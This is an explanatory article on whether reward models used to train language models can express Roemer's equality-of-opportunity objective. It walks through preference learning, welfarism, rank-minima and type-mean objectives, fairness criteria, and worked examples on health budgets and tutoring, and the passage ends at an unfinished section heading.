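# Representing distributive fairness objectives such as equal opportunity in learned reward models

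## Background: reward models, welfare and equality of opportunity

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgements to give numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. The language model produces a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Equality of opportunity is a principle of distributive justice. In the economist John Roemer's version, inequality is unjust insofar as it comes from circumstances people did not choose, such as their parents' education, and acceptable insofar as it comes from their own effort.

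Reward models are relevant to equality of opportunity when someone wants an AI system to pursue that principle, or wants to know whether a system already does. A reward model usually scores one response at a time, whereas equality of opportunity concerns how outcomes are distributed across groups of people. Whether the score can express the principle depends on the details of the reward model and on how equality of opportunity is defined.

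### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score either one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written reward formula. Developers later applied the approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

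The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. Technically, it minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the response the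 person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every response to a given prompt changes no predictions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same trained model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This is harmless when the aim is to find the best answer to each question, but it can be a problem for distributive questions, because comparing two answers to one person's prompt doesn't show whether that person ends up better or worse off than somebody else.

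### Training a policy on the reward

A policy, written $\pi$, is the AI's rule for choosing responses, possibly at random. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before reward training. Once the reward model is ready, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses across the prompts it is given. The second penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov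 and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves this equation for the reward and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It needs no separate reward model but targets the same optimum.

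Reward models have become more elaborate since then. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift from bare Bradley-Terry scores towards generative reward models, which write out reasoning or a critique before they judge, and towards rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. The training objective has changed less. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews scalar methods, which use a weighted sum or a similar rule to combine a response's scores on the separate criteria into one number. Training typically maximises the average of this number minus the same penalty. (Other systems keep a vector of scores or produce preference labels.) A developer using a scalar method can write "promotes equal opportunity" into a rubric, but the objective is still an average of scores for individual responses.

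### Welfarism

Economists who study social choice classify principles by the information they use. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, call a principle welfarist if it makes every comparison between alternatives using a single ranking of lists of welfare levels, with one entry per person. All other facts are non-welfare information, including facts about society (such as a free press) and about a particular person (such as a propensity to work hard or a liking for classical music). Anonymous welfarism also ignores who has which level, so it ranks all rearrangements of a list as equally good.

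The most familiar anonymous welfarist principle is utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare levels. Another depends only on the lowest level. Many others lie between these two, often giving extra weight to the worse off, so a welfarist can still care about inequality. But an anonymous welfarist cannot treat two equally unequal lists of welfare levels differently because of the reasons for the inequality.

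### From Rawls to Roemer

In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) trace the idea that those reasons matter back to John Rawls, who wanted to displace utilitarianism. Rawls argued that once basic liberties are secure, institutions should do as well as possible for those who have the least "primary goods", the things anyone needs whatever their plan of life. Using these goods instead of welfare as the measure left people responsible for the plan itself. He also insisted that the luck of birth, including inborn talent, is morally arbitrary. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), which applies this literature to machine learning, summarizes the Rawlsian view of opportunity as the claim that equally talented babies should have equal life prospects.

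In 1981, Ronald Dworkin made responsibility central to the debate about equality. He argued that equal welfare is the wrong goal because it would oblige society to subsidise people with expensive tastes. He proposed equalising resources instead, and counted talents and handicaps among them. Because people cannot transfer talents, Dworkin imagined them buying insurance against lacking talents or having a handicap before they knew which they would have.

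Roemer and Trannoy show that the imaginary insurance market can give less wealth to the person it should compensate. In their example, Andrea turns wealth into welfare at twice the rate of Bob, who has a handicap, and both are moderately averse to risk. The market gives Andrea two thirds of the total wealth and Bob one third, because wealth is more useful in the state of the world where it produces more welfare.

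Other philosophers drew the line between luck and responsibility differently. Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare. G. A. Cohen objected that circumstances partly shape people's preferences. For example, a child who grows up poor may come to dislike education because a lack of resources made school go badly, and it would be odd to hold the adult fully responsible for the resulting low wage.

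From 1993 onwards, Roemer developed a way to calculate equality of opportunity. *Circumstances* are the features of a person's situation that affect the outcome in question and are beyond their control. A *type*, written $t$, is the set of all people with the same circumstances. *Effort* covers the choices for which society holds people responsible. Roemer and Trannoy leave the list of circumstances to each society's own view of responsibility, so they do not have to settle the problem of free will first.

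Cohen's child shows why raw effort is an inadequate measure. If effort is measured in years of schooling, children of graduates will tend to score higher, partly because of their parents' education. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's *effort rank*, $p$, their percentile among people of the same type. Suppose the median child of graduates has sixteen years of schooling and the median child of early school-leavers has eleven. Both have $p = 0.5$, and Roemer counts them as having tried equally hard, because the distribution of effort within a type is a characteristic of the type, for which no member should be held responsible.

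If more effort brings a better outcome within each type, people in a type have the same rank by effort as by outcome, so an analyst can determine $p$ from outcomes without observing effort. However, this method counts every influence missing from the definition of the types, including luck, as effort. Roemer and Trannoy therefore treat the resulting measure of inequality of opportunity as a lower bound.

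On Roemer's account, opportunities are equal when people at the same effort rank do equally well whatever their type. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) applies almost the same definition to machine learning, where a decision rule satisfies it if, at every effort rank, the distribution of benefits is the same for all circumstances. When full equality can't be achieved, Roemer's objective compares policies by the worst-off type's outcome at each rank, averaged over the ranks.

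### Two societies with the same numbers

A four-person example shows that this objective is sensitive to differences that anonymous welfarism ignores. Two people are of type A and two are of type B. The numbers are outcomes on a common scale and can stand in for welfare levels.

| | A, lower rank | A, higher rank | B, lower rank | B, higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society X | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
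| Society Y | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The list of welfare levels contains two zeros and two tens in both societies, so the sum is 20 and the minimum is 0 in both. Every other anonymous welfare function also gives the two societies the same value, however strongly it favours the worse off, because X becomes Y when the higher-ranked A and the lower-ranked B trade places.

Roemer's objective gives X a score of 5 and Y a score of 0. In X, the worse-off type gets 0 at the lower rank and 10 at the higher, which averages to 5. In Y, the worse-off type is A at both ranks, and it gets 0 at each. The inequality in X is all within types, where Roemer attributes it to effort, while the inequality in Y is all between types. Telling X and Y apart therefore requires the type labels. Roemer and Trannoy call their approach non-welfarist for this reason, since a welfarist would look at the distribution of incomes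 and discard the data on who belongs to which type.

Dropping anonymity helps only a little. A welfarist could then count the first two people's outcomes double, which gives X 30 points and Y 20. But these weights are assigned to particular people, so they would stay the same if one of the two turned out to be of type B, whereas Roemer's ranking would change.

Welfarists have a serious argument for ignoring type labels. Blackorby and colleagues derive welfarism from three conditions on a ranking. First, it must cover every conceivable combination of welfare levels and other facts. Second, it must rank two alternatives as equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Third, how it ranks a pair may depend only on facts about that pair. Rejecting the second condition looks hard to justify, since it would allow "improvements" that benefit nobody. A defender of types does better to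 reject the first. It covers cases in which the same person has educated parents under one policy and uneducated parents under another, and the proof relies on such cases. No policy chosen today can change the schooling someone's parents had. If types are fixed in advance, Roemer's ranking can satisfy the other two conditions and still place X above Y.

### Two questions about a fair reward model

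A reward model can be fair in two senses. It can treat groups equally, by being equally accurate for each group or giving each equally high rewards. It can also represent equal opportunity as a goal, by scoring policies according to how they distribute outcomes across types.

Most machine-learning work on fair reward models is about equal treatment. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under fairness constraints and count a reward model as fair if it matches human preferences about equally well in every demographic group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions seven existing reward models reward. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) find that when one reward model averages over people who want different things, the majority's preferences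 dominate. In their controlled experiment, separating the preference groups during reward learning cut the gap in accuracy between the best and worst served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Whether a reward model is equally accurate for each group and whether it can distinguish X from Y are separate questions, and success on one is no evidence of success on the other. A model that predicted all four people's outcomes without error and added them up would pass an audit of its accuracy by group, but it would give both societies 20. Another model could misjudge type B somewhat more often than type A and still rank X above Y, provided its designers had built it to compare types.

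The vocabulary adds to the confusion because "equalized opportunity" in machine learning means equal true positive rates: qualified people are accepted at the same rate in every group. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses it as one of its measures and reports that its reward model narrows gaps between groups in a language model's decisions. The criterion concerns decisions about people, which brings it closer to distributive fairness, but it takes their qualifications as given. A Roemerian would first ask how far unchosen circumstances produced those qualifications.

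Equal treatment is the more pressing concern for much of what language models do. Two people who ask for help with the same spreadsheet formula, for example, are not competing for anything scarce. Distribution across types becomes important when an AI system allocates something scarce or advises those who do. Choi and colleagues note that language models are already used in healthcare, legislation and finance.

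Roemer and Trannoy give an example of a health budget that depends heavily on the objective. A ministry has $3,000 per head to spend on a population that is one quarter poor and three quarters rich. Both types get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. To maximise average life expectancy, the ministry would spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. Under Roemer's objective, it would spend $686 and $13,027 respectively, leaving a gap in life expectancy between rich and poor of less than a year. An AI adviser whose reward was average life expectancy would recommend the first budget, even if it were equally accurate about rich and poor patients. The ministry needs type labels to choose the policy, but hospitals can apply it knowing only a patient's diagnosis.

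Distribution also matters when one model serves many kinds of user, even if no answer takes anything away from anyone. A tutoring model could have an excellent average score while helping children of graduates a great deal and other children very little. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that fitting one reward to feedback from diverse people already aggregates their preferences, but implicitly and opaquely. They also suggest that a probability distribution over responses, instead of a single response, may be the thing to judge. Any one answer to a controversial question will leave out some relevant considerations, so fairness may be a reason not to give the same answer every time.

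## Writing the principle down as an objective

Training an AI system on equality of opportunity, or checking whether one already pursues it, requires expressing the principle as a formula that gives every policy a number. The policy can be a language model's rule for choosing responses or a ministry's spending plan, because the formula uses only the resulting outcomes. Roemer's version first requires deciding which outcome matters, which circumstances define the types, what counts as effort, and which policies are available.

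### Four decisions

Roemer and Trannoy favour narrow, measurable outcomes, such as income, life expectancy or a school graduation rate. They accept a general measure of utility only if its units are comparable between people, because the formula compares people's outcomes and then averages them. The outcome must also rise with effort within each type. Utility fails this condition if effort means hours of labour, which people usually dislike. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of Opportunity: A Progress Report*, avoids the problem by treating effort as industriousness, a trait that leads some people to work more and end up better off. For a tutoring model, exam results would satisfy both conditions.

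The choice of circumstances can greatly change the recommended policy. Roemer reports a study he did with the economist Julian Betts of how the United States could have used its school budget to equalise young men's later wages. The men were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 a year per pupil in 1989 dollars. With four types defined by parental education, the best policy is to spend $5,360 on each pupil in the least advantaged type and $1,110 on each in the most advantaged. This would do little for Black men as a group, whose share of the lowest-paid fifth would fall only from 38.1% to 35.3%.

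Betts and Roemer then defined types by race as well as parental education. The best policy now spends $8,840 on a Black pupil with less educated parents and $16,260 on a Black pupil with more educated parents. The figures for white pupils are $2,610 and $679. (Black pupils with less educated parents get the smaller of the two Black allocations because extra school spending had very little estimated effect on their wages.)

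Talent is a harder case than race. Roemer and Trannoy count IQ as a circumstance if it is measured before the age of consent, but acknowledge that many people think individuals deserve to gain from their intelligence. In Roemer's study of tax systems, the best income tax rate for Sweden was zero when types depended only on parental education, and 25.7% when they also depended on whether a person's IQ was above average. Not everything beyond a person's control has to count as a circumstance. Roemer and Trannoy would not call men disadvantaged if innate biology explained their shorter lives.

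Effort is hard to observe. Hours of work are a poor measure for employees, who may work part-time involuntarily. Years of schooling largely reflect what happened before a person was old enough to be held responsible. Even perfectly measured effort would be influenced by circumstances, which is why Roemer uses effort rank.

Deciding which policies to allow is also a moral choice. A health ministry could spend different amounts on rich and poor patients with the same illness. Roemer and Trannoy exclude such policies from their main example because the unequal spending would create antagonism between patients and providers and break the norm of treating like cases alike. The designer of a tutoring model must similarly decide whether the model may respond differently to two students because of their parents' education. If it may not, the best available policy could leave a larger gap between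 types.

### Roemer's objective

Write $v_t(p;\pi)$ for the outcome of people at effort rank $p$ in type $t$ under policy $\pi$. Roemer's objective, the mean of rank minima, is

$$W(\pi)=\int_0^1 \min_t v_t(p;\pi)\,dp.$$

Calculating $W$ involves sorting the members of each type by outcome, taking the worst-off type's outcome at each percentile, and averaging the results. On a graph of outcome against percentile, with one rising curve for each type, $W$ is the area under whichever curve is lowest at each point. A policy can change how hard people try, so each policy requires a new sorting.

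Roemer takes a minimum rather than requiring equality because a policy could make all types equal by making them equally badly off. He averages over ranks because usually no single policy is best at all of them. For example, the policy that does most for the worst-off type at the 30th percentile might not be the one that does most for the worst-off type at the 80th. Each percentile contains the same share of the population, so he gives each the same weight.

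Utilitarian and Rawlsian objectives can be written in the same notation. If $f_t$ is the share of the population in type $t$, they are respectively

$$\sum_t f_t\int_0^1 v_t(p;\pi)\,dp \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{t,\,p}\, v_t(p;\pi).$$

Roemer's formula combines the averages of the utilitarian formula with the minimum of the Rawlsian one. It is egalitarian about differences between types and utilitarian about differences between effort ranks.

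The utilitarian half is optional. Roemer and Trannoy say that equality of opportunity includes no theory of how much reward effort deserves, so they accept any objective that increases with the rank minima. Writing $m(p;\pi)$ for the minimum at rank $p$, one family of such objectives is

$$\left(\int_0^1 m(p;\pi)^{\rho}\,dp\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho\le 1.$$

Setting $\rho=1$ gives $W$, and lower values give more weight to the lower ranks. Suppose one policy has rank minima of 4 and 9, and another has 6 and 6. With $\rho=1$, the first policy scores 6.5 and the second scores 6. As $\rho$ approaches zero, both score 6, and with $\rho=-1$ the first scores about 5.5 and the second still scores 6. As $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$, only the lowest outcome matters and the objective becomes Rawlsian.

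A practical reason to choose a value below 1 is that analysts can never expect to observe every circumstance, as Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021) point out in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*. Some of the inequality within a type will therefore come from unrecorded disadvantages, and a planner may want to reduce it for that reason.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet start from a different view of reward, in which people with identical circumstances should receive equal resources. In one of their proposals, the planner calculates how much money each person would need to be as well off as they are now if they had the worst circumstances but made the same choices. Policies are better the more equal these hypothetical amounts are. The method does not require comparing people's outcomes on a common scale. Roemer and Trannoy object that equal resources are not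 always a neutral starting point, since the resulting outcomes depend on markets and property rights. They also worry that practitioners will hold people responsible for their observed choices, even though circumstances have shaped them.

### Rank minima and type means

The economist Dirk Van de gaer proposed taking the average before the minimum. The average outcome of type $t$ is its type return, $J_t(\pi)=\int_0^1 v_t(p;\pi)\,dp$, and the objective is the lowest type return:

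$$\min_t J_t(\pi).$$

This minimum of type means is never lower than the mean of rank minima, because at each rank the minimum is at most what any given type receives. The two are equal if the same type is worst off at every rank. They can come apart when the types' curves cross:

| | Lower rank | Higher rank | Type return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Type 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank minimum | 0 | 5 | |

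The minimum of type means is 5 and the mean of rank minima is 2.5. The two types have equal mean returns but are unequal at both ranks, with type 1 behind at the lower rank and ahead at the higher one. An alternative policy that gives both types 3 at the lower rank and 5 at the higher rank scores 4 on both objectives, so it is worse than the original policy by type means and better by rank minima.

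Brunori and colleagues describe two versions of the idea that society should compensate people for their circumstances. The "ex-ante" version compares the prospects of each type (people who share the same circumstances) before anyone's effort is known. The "ex-post" version compares people who have made the same effort. The two versions are inconsistent in general, so a designer has to choose between them.

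In 2002 Roemer had no strong preference between the two objectives and suggested using whichever was easier to compute. Roemer and Trannoy later argued for rank minima. They reasoned that the most unfairly treated people are those with the lowest outcome at their rank, and that no policy should count as an improvement unless some of them gain. The minimum of type means can rise even when none of them do. Suppose a new policy raised the outcome of the higher-ranked person in type 1 from 8 to the 10 in the table. The minimum of type means would rise from 4 to 5, although the only person to gain was already ahead of their counterpart in type 2. The mean of rank minima would stay at 2.5. A welfarist would reply that the gain left nobody worse off.

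The main reason to use type means is that they require less data. A developer does not have to measure effort or match people across types. Roemer and Trannoy recommend comparing types when information about effort is missing or unreliable, as it usually is. For a tutoring model, a developer would need only the average exam result of each type. These averages are also closer to the ones that reward training already uses.

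### Equal true positive rates and related criteria

The machine-learning criterion of equal true positive rates requires $P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{qualified},t)$ to be the same for every type $t$. A decision rule either meets this condition or fails it, while Roemer's objective ranks all policies. A rule that rejects everyone meets the condition, because its true positive rate is zero for every type.

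The two can also favour opposite policies. Suppose a college has 40 places and 200 applicants, 100 of each type. Sixty applicants of type A are qualified, but only 20 of type B are, because their schools were worse. If the college admits 30 qualified applicants from A and 10 from B, the true positive rate is 50% in both groups. If it admits 20 qualified applicants from each, the rates are 33% and 100%. If the outcome is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, both the mean of rank minima and the minimum of type means are 0.1 for the 30–10 split and 0.2 for the 20–20 split. Every admitted student is qualified under either policy, so the choice between them depends on whether type B's shortage of qualified applicants is itself an injustice that admissions should offset.

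*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) makes such disagreements explicit by mapping fairness criteria onto theories of equal opportunity. It distinguishes the utility a person actually gets from a decision, $a$, from the utility the person should get given what they are accountable for, $d$. The difference, $u=a-d$, is the person's advantage or disadvantage from the system's errors. Fairness requires that people who are alike in what they are accountable for have the same prospects of $u$, regardless of group.

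What "alike" means depends on the theory. In their example, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the version they call Rawlsian, which compares effort in absolute terms, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. On the luck egalitarian version, which uses Roemer's ranks, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, since each is the more educated person of their gender. Different choices of $a$, $d$ and theory produce the familiar criteria:

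| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Deserved utility $d$ | Actual utility $a$ | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people accepted | The same for everyone | Predicted label | Rawlsian |
| Equality of odds | Acceptance rates among the qualified and among the unqualified | True label | Predicted label | Rawlsian |
| Accuracy parity | Average squared error | The same for everyone | Squared error | Rawlsian |
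| Predictive value parity | Share of accepted people who are qualified, and of rejected people who are not | Predicted label | True label | Luck egalitarian |

Equal true positive rates are the half of equality of odds that concerns qualified people. The mapping shows that equality of odds assumes everyone with the same true label deserves the same treatment, but labels may reflect past injustice, as Heidari and colleagues say. The problem with accuracy parity is that it counts errors in a person's favour the same as errors against them. Predictive value parity makes sense only where people are accountable for their predicted risk, as when the law punishes drunk drivers for endangering others whether or not they crash.

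Heidari and colleagues also use the mapping to reinterpret proofs that equality of odds and predictive value parity cannot both hold in general. The two criteria assume different views of what people are accountable for. In most settings at most one of those views is acceptable, so there is usually no moral reason to want both criteria.

The mapping of predictive value parity is looser than the others because the proof treats everyone with the same yes-or-no prediction as having the same rank. In the 30–10 split above, though, the admitted students are the top 30% of one type and the top 10% of the other, which are different ranks in Roemer's sense. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* endorses equality of opportunity as a framework for machine learning but argues more broadly that turning moral reasoning into proofs hides the value judgements that practitioners should be able to defend.

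For predictions with more than two values, Heidari and colleagues propose maximising the lowest average utility of any type while keeping prediction error below a limit. They tested this by predicting violent crime in 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether most residents were white. A rival method that balanced prediction errors between the two groups almost eliminated the gap in errors, but left the worse-off group with much lower average utility than their own method did. They invented the utility functions for illustration, so the experiment shows that a method can balance errors without producing good outcomes, but not how often this happens.

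### What ends up counted as effort

Roemer's method counts missing circumstances as effort, so measured inequality of opportunity is a lower bound. Suppose four people have outcomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The people with 2 and 6 have less educated parents, and the people with 4 and 8 have more educated parents. These two types have mean outcomes of 4 and 6, and the variance between the means is 1. The variance of all four outcomes is 5, so parental education accounts for 20% of the inequality. An analyst then learns that the people with 2 and 4 grew up in a poor region and the other two in a rich one. Including region makes each person a separate type, so circumstances account for 100% of the inequality. Splitting types can never reduce the variance between their means, so the original 20% was a lower bound. Roemer infers that policies based on a short list of circumstances compensate disadvantaged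 people too little.

The bound fails if society holds people responsible for the missing factor. Suppose a society thinks people deserve the rewards of their intelligence, and children of graduates have higher measured IQs on average. Comparing types by parental education will then count some of the effect of intelligence as an effect of circumstances, and so overstate inequality of opportunity by that society's standards.

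Estimates of how much inequality circumstances explain can be very uncertain. Roemer and Trannoy cite estimates by Judith Niehues and Andreas Peichl that circumstances explain between 10% and 95% of wage inequality among American men, and between 20% and 70% in Germany. They also cite a study that sorted Swedish men into 1,152 types, based on characteristics such as parental income, family structure and IQ. Even with that many types, more than 70% of the variance in income remained unexplained, which could be due to effort, luck or unmeasured circumstances.

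Several critics object to treating rank as effort even when the types are complete. Effort has many dimensions, such as how long people study and which subjects they choose, and it isn't obvious how to combine them into a single ranking. Luck can also affect outcomes differently at different levels of effort. Arnaud Lefranc, Nicolas Pistolesi and Trannoy respond by treating luck as a third factor. They accept inequality caused by luck, so long as people who make the same effort have the same distribution of luck whatever their type.

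Some philosophers and economists raise a deeper objection because they hold people responsible for their preferences. Roemer thinks a type's distribution of effort is a circumstance, because what people with a certain background do is evidence of what was accessible to them. Roemer and Trannoy attribute to Dworkin and Fleurbaey the view that people are responsible for choices that follow from preferences they identify with. On that view, if fewer people in one type want to go to university, and those who don't are content with that preference, there may be nothing to compensate. The political philosopher Brian Barry likewise wanted to reward absolute effort, not effort relative to one's type.

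*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* argues that effort and circumstances cannot be separated at all. A child with a talent for acrobatics who grows up in a circus family practises hard, so the family invests in the child, who then practises harder. The eventual skill is the product of both effort and circumstances. This is less of a problem for ranking people within their type, which doesn't require dividing their achievements into two parts. The paper recognises this as an advantage of Roemer's approach, but points out that a ranking within each type does not determine how to choose between the best candidates of different types. That gap is serious for an employer with one vacancy, but less so for someone comparing whole policies, who needs only the outcomes at each rank.

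Some of these disputes matter more in practice than others. A French study of health by Florence Jusot and colleagues, which Roemer and Trannoy describe, found that choosing to reward absolute rather than relative effort made little difference to measured inequality. But adding one circumstance greatly changed the recommended school budget in the United States. A designer with limited time should probably focus more on the list of circumstances than on the definition of effort.

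### The health budget in full

In Roemer and Trannoy's health ministry example, the ministry has $3,000 per person for a population that is 25% poor and 75% rich. Effort is the quality of a person's lifestyle, $q$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the poor and between 0.5 and 1.5 among the rich. A person at rank $p$ within their group therefore has $q=p$ if poor and $q=p+0.5$ if rich. A policy sets the spending on each case of cancer, $x_C$, and each case of tuberculosis, $x_T$, whoever the patient is.

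The chance of cancer is $1-2q/3$ for both types. The chance of tuberculosis is $1-q/3$ for the poor and zero for the rich. Averaged over lifestyles, a third of the rich and two thirds of the poor get cancer, and five sixths of the poor get tuberculosis. About 57% of the poor get both diseases, 26% get only tuberculosis and 9% get only cancer.

People who escape both diseases live to 70. Roemer and Trannoy's formulas for life expectancy simplify to a loss of

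$$\frac{20}{x_C+1}\ \text{years from cancer and}\quad \frac{400}{x_T+10}\ \text{years from tuberculosis}.$$

Without treatment, the losses are 20 and 40 years, and a person with both diseases suffers the larger loss. Cancer is twice as common as tuberculosis in the whole population, so the budget constraint is $2x_C+x_T=14{,}400$. Spending one more dollar per cancer case leaves two dollars less per tuberculosis case.

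The poor are worse off than the rich at every rank, so the mean of rank minima is the average life expectancy of the poor, and the minimum of type means leads to the same policy. The table compares that policy with the one that maximises average life expectancy in the whole population. The shortfalls from 70 years follow from the formulas.

| | Equal opportunity | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per cancer case | $686 | $1,915 |
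| Spending per tuberculosis case | $13,027 | $10,571 |
| Average shortfall, poor | 10.3 days | 11.9 days |
| Average shortfall, rich | 3.5 days | 1.3 days |
| Average shortfall, everyone | 5.2 days | 3.9 days |

The equal-opportunity budget spends so little on cancer because of the people who have both diseases. Under either budget, tuberculosis shortens their lives more than cancer does, so better cancer treatment does not help them. It helps only people who have cancer alone, who make up 9% of the poor and 33% of the rich. When the budget changes from the highest-average one to the equal-opportunity one, the poor gain about a day and a half of life each and the rich lose a little over two days. A gap of about a week remains between the types.

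Other objectives and policy sets give different budgets. A Rawlsian ministry would look only at the poor people with the worst lifestyles, who are certain to get both diseases. It would make the two losses equal by spending about $654 on each case of cancer and $13,092 on each case of tuberculosis. If the ministry could also spend different amounts on rich and poor cancer patients, it could maximise the minimum of type means by spending about $247 on a rich patient's cancer, $1,102 on a poor patient's and $13,222 on each case of tuberculosis. Both types would then lose 9.8 days on average. Compared with the equal-opportunity budget in the table, the poor would gain half a day and the rich would lose more than six.

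The example also shows how precise a learned version of the objective might need to be. One budget spends almost three times as much on each cancer case as the other, yet their scores on Roemer's objective differ by only a day and a half of life expectancy. An AI system trained on the right objective could still choose the wrong budget if its estimates of poor patients' life expectancy were off by a couple of days.

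## Testing whether a score for single responses can express it

A reward model fully expresses an objective if average reward ranks all policies in the same order as the objective does. Most versions of equality of opportunity fail this test, and more data or a larger model would not help. Average reward always ranks a mixture of two policies between them, whereas an objective that protects the worst-off type can rank the mixture above both.

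### Average reward and mixtures

For a policy that answers one prompt at a time, expected reward is

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of prompts that are $x$. Each response contributes its score multiplied by how often the policy gives it, so expected reward is linear in those frequencies. Suppose a developer follows policy $\pi_A$ with probability $\lambda$ and policy $\pi_B$ otherwise. Every response then has a frequency that is a weighted average of its frequencies under the two policies, and therefore

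$$J_r(\text{mixture})=\lambda J_r(\pi_A)+(1-\lambda)J_r(\pi_B).$$

If $\pi_A$ scores 4 and $\pi_B$ scores 8, an even mixture scores 6, and no mixture can score more than 8.

The same is true of tasks with many steps. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) express a policy's expected return as a sum over every action in every situation. Each term is the reward for the action multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later steps counting for less. An agent that picks one of two policies at random at the start of each task has frequencies between theirs, so its return is between theirs too. Their results concern Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. A reward model that reads a conversation before scoring the next response meets this condition if the "situation" includes the conversation so far.

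### Two teaching styles

A hypothetical tutoring model teaches classes containing both types of student and must use one style for the whole class. Style A raises exam results by 10 points for type 1 and 2 points for type 2. Style B raises them by 2 points for type 1 and 10 points for type 2. The model could also choose the style for each class by coin toss, and each type would then gain 6 points on average across many classes.

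| Policy | Type 1 return | Type 2 return | Minimum of type means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Always B | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 6 | 6 | 6 |

No reward for single lessons can reproduce the last column. It would have to give A and B the same average score because the objective ranks them equally, so the coin toss would get that score too. The same problem arises without a tie. If style B gave type 1 a gain of 3 instead of 2, the objective would rank B above A but still rank the coin toss above both.

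Adding type labels to the reward does not solve the problem. If the reward counts type 2's gains double, A scores 14, B scores 22 and the coin toss scores 18, so B scores highest. Avoiding randomness doesn't help either. If algebra and geometry take equal time, a tutor could give both types an average of 6 by using A for algebra and B for geometry, or the reverse. The objective ranks both of these split policies above using one style throughout. But the rewards of the two split policies add up to the same total as those of "always A" and "always B", since each pair uses each style once in each subject. The split policies therefore can't both score higher than both single-style policies.

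The coin toss is arguably no improvement, because one type still gains only 2 points in every class. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) distinguishes *ex-ante* fairness, which compares people's expected outcomes, from *ex-post* fairness, which must hold in every possible outcome. In the allocation problems it studies, randomising cannot improve an *ex-post* guarantee. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a similar choice for AI agents with several goals. A designer can take the minimum of the average returns, or take the minimum in each episode and then average. If each class is an episode, the second method gives all three policies a score of 2, and an ordinary reward can express this method by scoring each lesson by its smaller gain.

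The right choice depends on how the outcomes will be used. If the students in each class compete with one another for a single scholarship, the result in each class matters. If students from all the classes later compete in a national labour market, each type's average across classes matters more. Type returns are averages of this kind, so the negative result applies to objectives built from them. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones when a welfare function that favours the worse off is applied to average returns.

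### Which objectives reduce to one reward

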